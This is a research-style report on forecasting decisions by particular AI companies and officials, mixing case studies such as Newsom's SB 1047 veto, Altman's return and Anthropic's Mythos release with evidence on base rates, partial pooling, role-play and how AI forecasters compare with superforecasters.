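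Newsom gave a strong hint of his decision on 17 September, when he worried aloud about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills*). *AI 82 The Governor Ponders* (2024), by a supporter of the bill, treats the remark as a sign that Newsom had accepted the opponents' arguments. But he had also signed five other AI bills that week, so a forecaster who looked only at his general attitude to regulating AI could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

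Three days after the remark, traders in the play-money Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, of a signature at 17% and of the bill becoming law unsigned at 6%. Traders in a separate Manifold market, based on a Metaculus question, gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

For this bill, which mattered more to AI companies than any other, the 15% base rate has a Brier score of 0.72 and the 77% market price has a score of 0.05 (lower is better). Forecasting a 15% chance of a veto for every bill in 2024 would have scored 0.13, so the base rate was a good forecast for a typical bill even though it was a very bad one here.

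Forecasters could predict Newsom's veto of SB 1047 without knowing his true motive. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Several commenters on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* doubted that these were his real reasons. The forecasters who had cited his ambitions correctly predicted the veto, but they could have been wrong about why he would do it, in which case their theory might fail on the next bill.

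### Sam Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 11% of the chief executives in Berry and Fowler's sample left their jobs each year, or roughly one in 450 in any given week. Traders seem to have had no better information than this base rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), the price of a Manifold contract on Altman was steady from September until it collapsed on the day he was fired.

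A forecaster could have known that, unusually, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and did not answer to shareholders. That was a reason to put the yearly risk of the board dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, somewhat above average, but not to expect it in November. Traders later concluded that the main cause was Altman's attempt to remove a board member, a dispute that outsiders had not known about.

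Altman's return was easier to foresee, but only in the couple of days before it happened. On the day after the firing, *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO* reported that, according to the markets, Altman would probably not return within a year and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, was the favourite to succeed him. The board then appointed Emmett Shear instead. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that the price of a contract on Altman's return rose from 10% to about 50% during Monday 20 November, with a dip to 18% around midday, and was at 55% by the next day. OpenAI announced an agreement for his return on 22 November. His return became official a week later (Metz 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*).

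The decisive new information was that most of OpenAI's staff demanded that the remaining directors resign, and hundreds threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, where he had an offer. The employees had no vote, but the company was worth little without them. Fired chief executives rarely return within a week, so a forecaster relying on the base rate would have put the chance of Altman's return close to zero. A forecaster who studied only the directors would have done no better, since they had just fired him.

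Even with all this in the news, traders were almost evenly split the day before the agreement. The 55% price that day has a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.81 for the 10% price a day earlier. The market was also small, with just over $275,000 bet in total according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023), so a few enthusiastic traders could have caused some of the swings.

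### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In late February 2026, after a dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. No American firm had received this label before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The base rate for American companies was therefore zero, which is clearly too low a forecast once a defence secretary has started threatening a particular company.

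The announcement left it unclear whether the designation had legally begun. A Manifold question about it had already closed as a "yes" when its creator asked the moderators to reopen it, because a public statement was not enough without the legal paperwork (Manifold, *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?*, 2026). The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 5 March.

Forecasters had more evidence about whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would survive. A few days after the announcement, traders gave it a 28% chance of surviving. Astral Codex Ten thought the courts would probably side with Anthropic because the Pentagon had undermined its own case. Hegseth planned to keep using Anthropic's products for another six months, which was inconsistent with the claim that they threatened national security, and he had signed a similar contract with OpenAI.

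These facts about the Pentagon were accurate, but they seem to have supported the wrong prediction. The Next Web reports that a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court in California had struck down a parallel designation in August, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, the 28% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.52, though one more vote for Anthropic would have given it a much better score.

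Traders may have judged the consequences better. After the announcement, the probability they gave to Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. They expected the label to affect mainly the company's military work, a small part of its business. A decision that is almost impossible to predict can still leave a forecast of the company's growth mostly accurate.

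### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

A data leak in March 2026 revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic confirmed that selected users were already testing it. Traders then bet on when it would be released. Under the terms of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026), a release had to give the general public access.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations only and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, for the public. Octagon AI (2026) reports that the price of a contract on Mythos's public release before 1 August fell by 82 percentage points that day, to 7%. Before the launch, traders had put the chance of that release at 89%, which gives a Brier score of 0.79.

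The forecasters were right that Anthropic was about to launch its new generation of models, but wrong about the name and the access rules. Anthropic controlled both, just as OpenAI controlled the risk category it deleted in 2025. Anthropic had so far limited Mythos to selected users, so a forecaster could have asked whether the restriction would continue. But nobody could have derived a probability from earlier launches, because the company had never split a generation this way.

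When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only for approved organisations, a contract on a public Mythos release by the end of the year traded as high as 39% and as low as 13% within an hour (Hari, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*). The price then settled between 15% and 24%, close to the 17% of mid-August. Hari gets a similar figure, 21%, by assuming an 85% chance of another launch by the end of the year and a one in four chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name.

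A related contract paid out the same day. It required only that Anthropic publicly release a new model of the same class, named either Mythos or Fable, and Fable 5.1 qualified. Before the announcement, traders had given this an 89% chance by the start of November. In June they had been just as confident that Mythos would be released publicly, and they were wrong. The September question was easier because either name counted and Anthropic only had to keep launching models, as it regularly did.

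### Predictions that nobody selected for surprise

| Question | Market price | When | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Newsom veto SB 1047? | 77% | Nine days before | Yes | 0.05 |
| Will Altman return? | 55% | One day before | Yes | 0.20 |
| Will Anthropic's designation survive? | 28% | Almost seven months before | Yes, so far | 0.52 |
| Will the public get Mythos before 1 August? | 89% | Just before the launch | No | 0.79 |

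The average score is 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. But these cases are well known partly because they were surprising, and few people write about a bill that a governor signs as expected. A fair test requires grading every prediction on a list fixed in advance.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial successes and 23 were misses. The table uses State of AI Report's verdicts but adds this report's own grouping, by who could make each prediction come true.

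| What the prediction depended on | Predictions | Hits | Partial | Misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two named companies, governments or official bodies | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Any one of many possible actors | 35 | 19 | 5 | 11 | 54% |
| A trend that no single actor decides | 19 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 47% |

The named group includes predictions about decisions, such as whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and about research results, such as whether Facebook would make a breakthrough in augmented reality. A typical prediction in the middle group is that some open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1. The trend group includes predictions about total investment in humanoid robots.

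Predictions that any of several actors could fulfil did best and those about named actors did worst, as probability theory suggests. The difference could still be due to chance, since a random draw of 15 of the 69 predictions would include five or fewer hits about one time in six.

Accuracy also varied with the person or company named. Three of the four predictions about DeepMind were hits, all about research breakthroughs, which DeepMind was already producing regularly. Only two of the other 11 predictions in the group were hits: that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm, and that regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

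Some of the grouping is debatable. The prediction that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion counts as a trend because investors set a company's market value. The prediction that Nvidia would keep its dominant market position also counts as a trend. Moving both to the named group would raise that group's hit rate only to 35%. Anyone sorting the predictions now also knows how they turned out, which could influence borderline choices.

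A bigger problem is that the predictions have no probabilities attached. State of AI Report deliberately favours unlikely events, and the events it predicted for named actors may have been less likely than the others. Readers therefore can't tell from the record whether the forecasters were overconfident. The forecasters also grade their own predictions, and State of AI Report advises readers to be suspicious of the partial successes.

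Its own analysis by topic shows a similar pattern. If a partial success counts as half a hit, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the missed predictions were right about the direction but too early. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

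The State of AI Report also describes errors in which it predicted the right trend but named the wrong company. It predicted that Apple's research would speed up the spread of AI that runs on personal devices. Apple did ship such features, but its research did not drive the trend. The prediction might have been right if it had left Apple out.

### Which company will have the best model

Prediction markets also let people bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. This race is often close. In late 2025, four companies held the top rank at different times within 25 days. When two companies are about equally likely to lead at the end of the month, even a well-calibrated trader can do little better than guess, but an employee who knew that one of them would release a stronger model that week could do far better.

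The accuracy of such a market therefore depends heavily on the date of the price. On the last day, traders can read the current ranking and will nearly always be right unless a new model appears within hours. Prices from several weeks earlier would better test whether traders can predict what each company will do.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how the question is worded. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard within a year. It counted the prediction as correct after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in July 2026 on a web development leaderboard run by Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Any Chinese laboratory could have fulfilled the prediction, on any major leaderboard and at any time in the year. Kimi K3 did not lead overall, so a forecast that its developer would have the best general model would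 have been wrong.

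## Methods for adjusting a forecast to a particular person or company

Traders' forecasts became much more accurate when they adjusted the base rate for vetoes to what they knew about Newsom, but much less accurate when they trusted their reading of Anthropic and expected a public release of Mythos. Since the 1920s, researchers have studied whether people improve on statistical predictions by adding what they know about a case, mostly in predictions about patients, prisoners and students.

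### The professor with the broken leg

In statistical prediction, a formula turns data into a forecast, for example by counting how similar cases turned out. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence informally, as a doctor or a parole board does. The best-known argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book comparing the two methods. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the forecast to almost zero.

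Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right. Suppose an observer lowers the forecast from 90% to 10% whenever Glotz seems unlikely to go out. If he stays at home, the change improves that Friday's Brier score from 0.81 to 0.01. If he goes out, it worsens the score by the same amount. The changes therefore improve the average score only if the observer is right more than half the time. Glotz stays at home on only one Friday in ten, so someone who chose exceptions at random would be right about 10% of the time. A broken leg easily meets the standard, but an impression that he looks tired probably doesn't.

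In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two baseball players had won a most valuable player award. The researchers told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer, and people who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested letting people override a formula in only a few settings.

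Direct comparisons of people with formulas are much more common. Recht summarises a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 comparisons. The formula was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the person was clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a later review of 48 comparisons, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%.

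In most of these studies, the person and the formula used the same data, or the person had more. Extra information sometimes helped. In one intensive care study, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a standard scoring system did, although a later version of the system beat doctors' judgement. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, it didn't help. Interviewers met the prisoners and could read their files, but none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with whether a parolee failed within a year. A formula that used three facts from the files had a correlation of 0.22, which is also poor (1 would be perfect).

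Dawes found one reason why case details help less than people expect. His department at the University of Oregon had decided to automatically reject graduate applicants whose grades and test scores were too low. Without telling his colleagues, he sent them any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength. They rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission, because for each one there was another above the cut-off with a comparable strength. A forecaster who learns that xAI had to rewrite its training software should similarly ask how often other companies have had setbacks as serious. If such setbacks are common, the trend already reflects their effect.

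### Why averages favour statistical rules

Recht argues that statistical rules win these contests almost by definition, because the researchers score both sides by their average accuracy. With the Brier score, the argument takes one line of algebra. Let q be the share of similar cases in which the event happens, and p the forecast. The expected score (lower is better) is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

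The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster, so the best possible forecast is p = q, the frequency among similar cases. If companies meet their announced dates 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.04 worse per question, on average, than one who always says 30%. A forecaster who adjusts the forecast for each company, but on average has no better information, also loses accuracy with every move away from 30%.

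The argument requires that both sides use the same data, there are only a few possible outcomes, and the future resembles the past. So the meta-analyses don't prove that knowledge of a particular case is useless. Knowing about the broken leg moves the case into a smaller group, Fridays on which Glotz can't walk, where q is close to zero. Information about an AI company is valuable for the same reason. News that the company has lost its chief scientist should change a forecast only if companies that lose their chief scientist deliver late more often than others. The change should be about as large as the difference in their records.

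Some psychologists rejected any use of group rates to predict what one person will do. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance, because the pattern of that person's life determines what happens. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later replied to the same objection in medicine that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their earlier patients either. A forecaster who calls Elon Musk unique still has to predict his behaviour from something, usually his past promises, which can be counted.

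Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within a few years. AI changes much faster than most medical populations, as the recent bend in METR's time-horizon trend shows.

Dawes and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge to improve the formula instead of overriding it case by case. In one study they describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and also judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements barely predicted how long patients would live. A formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had noticed useful signs but combined them badly.

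An AI forecaster could copy this by asking people who follow a company to rate specific things, such as whether a model has finished training and whether senior staff have left, and then using past releases to weight their ratings. But few companies have made enough comparable releases to estimate many weights.

### When managers changed sales forecasts

Companies that predict sales face a problem closer to that of AI forecasting, because their managers often know about events the software leaves out, such as a planned promotion. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer, all based in Britain. At each company, staff could change the software's forecast for any product. At the food company, they changed 91% of the forecasts.

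At the companies other than the retailer, changes to the forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The gain depended heavily on the size and direction of the change. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives details for the three manufacturers. In the table, a change is large if it is above the median for its company and direction, and errors are percentages of actual sales.

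| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| All changes in the right direction but too large | 32% | 25% |
| Average error before the change | 29% | 47% |
| Average error after the change | 40% | 27% |
| Median error before the change | 20% | 21% |
| Median error after the change | 18% | 16% |

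Small upward changes were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Fildes and Goodwin think managers often made small changes just to show that they were doing their job, or because they didn't trust their information. Large changes were riskier for managers, since senior staff would notice if they went wrong, so managers usually made them only for a good reason. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that small changes often made forecasts worse.

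Upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average, because some of them were far too high. Part of the contrast with downward changes arises because the researchers measured error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. But managers also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast, which doesn't depend on the error measure. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

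They calculate that if managers had made only downward changes, the average gain per change would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. But more than half of the changes were upward, and leaving those forecasts as the software produced them would have gained nothing. Averaged over all the forecasts that managers actually changed, the gain would have been about nine points.

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. The researchers found that the staff were often estimating a different quantity, the amount of stock that would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks. Some respondents to the 2025 survey may have misread its revenue question in a similar way.

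More recent evidence is less favourable to managers. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Managers' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. There was weak evidence that managers made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the changed forecasts for their usual bias made them more accurate.

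For AI, the most useful lesson is to leave an aggregate forecast alone unless there is a strong reason for a sizeable change. The lesson about favouring downward changes applies less well. Executives who announce release dates are optimistic in much the same way as managers, so a forecaster has good reason to trust evidence of a delay more than a promise of an early launch. But forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical results have often been too low, and accepting only downward changes would have made them worse.

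### Shrinking a company's record towards the average

A forecaster with a good reason to change a forecast may still not know how large the change should be. About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went too far, and another third went in the wrong direction. Election experts also moved their forecasts away from the polls in the right direction, but too far. Partial pooling limits this error by moving the forecast only part of the way from the trend to the company's own record.

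Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's last four releases came an average of three months after the dates the trend predicted. The laboratory may be slow, or it may have been unlucky four times. To decide how much of the three months to believe, the forecaster needs two spreads, both measured as standard deviations. W is the spread of releases within a laboratory around its own average, here 4 months. B is the spread between laboratories' true averages, here 2 months. With n past releases:

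weight = B²/(B² + W²/n)

adjustment = weight × average past delay

The weight is 4/(4 + 16/4) = 0.5, so the forecaster should expect the next model 1.5 months after the trend date, half the past delay.

The range also has to allow for what the forecaster still doesn't know about the laboratory. The remaining variance of its true average is B² × (1 − weight) = 2. Adding the variance of 16 for a single release gives 18, so the standard deviation is about 4.2 months. The trend date is therefore 1.5/4.2 = 0.35 standard deviations before the expected date, and the chance that the model is ready by the trend date falls from 50% to about 36%. A forecaster who applied the full three-month delay and a standard deviation of 4 months would put that chance at 23%.

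A longer record with the same average deserves more weight:

| Past releases, on average three months late | Weight | Adjustment in months | Chance of being ready by the trend date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 28% |

These figures are for when the model is ready. To forecast its release, the forecaster also has to estimate the chance that the company will release the model by the trend date if it is ready by then. If that chance is 80%, as an illustration, the probability of a release by the trend date is 0.36 × 0.8, or about 29%. The 80% needs its own evidence, because cautious managers can hold back a model that engineers finished on time, and past training delays are little help in predicting whether a company will restrict access.

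The result depends heavily on B, which the forecaster has to estimate from other laboratories. Raising B from 1 month to 4 months would raise the weight on the four releases from 0.2 to 0.8 and the adjustment from 0.6 to 2.4 months. With only five or six large AI companies to compare, no one can estimate B precisely.

The formula also assumes that the four delays had separate causes. If they all came from one faulty data centre, they count as little more than a single delay, and the weight should be close to 0.2. If the laboratory has since replaced its data centre or its management, its old record may no longer apply, so the forecaster should give that record less weight and the trend more.

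Partial pooling has worked well where data are plentiful. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which the statistician Donald Rubin predicted students' results at 82 American law schools from their college grades and admission test scores. A formula fitted to one school's students picked up some of that year's chance variation, while a single formula for all the schools ignored real differences between them. Rubin moved each school's formula part of the way towards the average. On new data, the adjusted formulas generally predicted better than either alternative. Cai and colleagues had similar success with families of language models. Neither study tested forecasts of release dates, for which the records are far shorter.

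### Predicting decisions with role-play and past cases

Past delays don't help much with a decision that a person has never faced. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon had no record of designating American companies. Researchers have tested several ways to predict the outcome of such conflicts.

Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared forecasts of six real conflicts by game theorists, people using unaided judgement and role-players. According to *Role Play Works*, participants chose the most likely decision from a list. In the role-play, called simulated interaction, students acted out the dispute as the opposing sides, and their decision served as the forecast. Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, covers eight conflicts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds structured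 analogies, a method he developed further with Scott Armstrong. An expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is and predicts the outcome that the closest ones suggest.

| Method | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 45% |
| Students in simulated interaction | 62% |

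Experts using unaided judgement were also right about one time in three. Green reports that neither they nor the game theorists did better than chance, but experts using structured analogies did. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although the experts had expected to beat the students whatever method they used.

Earlier tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports that across five real situations, role-playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions, compared with 16% of 172 by unaided experts. Role-players should read about their own role before the situation, so that they see it from that side. The method works best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change.

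The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Green's 105 role-play forecasts all concerned the same eight conflicts, and students acting out the same conflict tend to reach the same decision. If two of the eight had ended differently, the success rate could have been much lower. Choosing from a list is also easier than answering most AI questions, which require a probability and a date.

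Still, students did strikingly well without knowing the people they were playing. The roles seem to have included much of what they needed, namely what each side wanted and how it could respond to the other. A role-play of OpenAI's 2023 crisis might have revealed how much power the employees had. It would probably have helped less with predicting the date of a model release, which depends more on engineering than on an opponent's next move.

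Structured analogies are less accurate but easier to use. A forecaster could have listed cases in which a government restricted a domestic company on security grounds and the company sued. The main danger is that forecasters choose analogies to fit a conclusion they have already reached, so they should list and rate the cases before looking up how they ended.

### AI systems compared with expert forecasters

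AI systems can now do much of this work, including finding base rates and reading the news about a company. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover regularly published figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and are often about single events.

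In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and a system from the company Cassi AI now ranked above them on market questions too. The institute considers the market result more significant because many market questions need judgement about new situations. It also warned that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

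Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the benchmark in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly, without the teamwork that usually makes them more accurate, and that some AI systems copy the market price given in their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers had a 0.994 correlation with the prices. At the time, superforecasters were still clearly ahead on market questions.

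The superforecasters could see market prices as well, so a fairer test is whether either side was more accurate than those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price the forecaster had seen, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The table uses ForecastBench's scale, on which higher is better and 100 is perfect.

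| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's standard models without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without a market price, the standard models did little better than answering 50% every time. These models have fewer tools than the best systems, so the result probably understates what AI can do alone. But it shows how much of a good score on event questions can come from an existing aggregate. Even when the standard models were given the price, they adjusted it and scored lower than if they had copied it, just as the baseball experts did worse than the rule they had been given.

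Dominus also found that half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little to predict. The average forecaster was less accurate than the market overall, but did best relative to it when the price was near 50%. This is consistent with case-specific knowledge being most useful when the outcome is close.

Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison, because professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions during the same period and the systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions, scoring the difference between the two teams' combined forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. If the AI team gave 60% to what actually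 happened, a 20-point gap means the professionals gave it about 73%, and a 1.25-point gap means they gave it just under 61%.

The AI systems were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. AI systems may be better at finding base rates than at predicting what executives will do, but these scores can't confirm that because Metaculus divides the results by question format, not by whether a single company or person decides the answer.

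Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system, so the AI team gained more from combining forecasts than would be expected from its members' individual scores. Teams of two to ten AI systems performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse because they included weaker forecasters.

### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

These findings suggest a short procedure for a forecaster who has an aggregate forecast and some information about the person or company involved.

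1. Write down the aggregate forecast and its range before studying the actor. This gives the later version something to beat, and makes it harder to choose a base rate that fits a favourite story.
2. Name the decision that would settle the question and the person who can make it. For a model release, this includes the name of the product and who will get access, since those details decided the Mythos question.
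3. Use only evidence that has a date earlier than the forecast, and record why it matters. Newsom's public worries about SB 1047 qualify, while an explanation of his motives written after the veto doesn't. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.
4. Shrink the adjustment according to the length and consistency of the actor's record. If the evidence supports only a tiny change, keep the aggregate forecast.
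5. Widen the range to allow for differences between actors. In the laboratory example, the spread is 4 months if the forecaster knows the laboratory's habits exactly, 4.2 after four releases and about 4.5 for a new laboratory with no record.
6. Score both versions when the result is known, including the cases in which the adjustment made the forecast worse.

Testing whether small adjustments improve accuracy requires many questions. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly lowers a probability from 50% to 36%, and 36% is exactly right each time. The expected Brier score improves by only about 0.02 per question, so the average gain would take about 190 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. No laboratory releases that many major models, so the forecaster would have to combine results from many companies. Larger adjustments need fewer questions. Eight would be enough to reach the same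 threshold for adjustments as large as the one from Newsom's 15% base rate to the market's 77%, if the adjusted probabilities were right.
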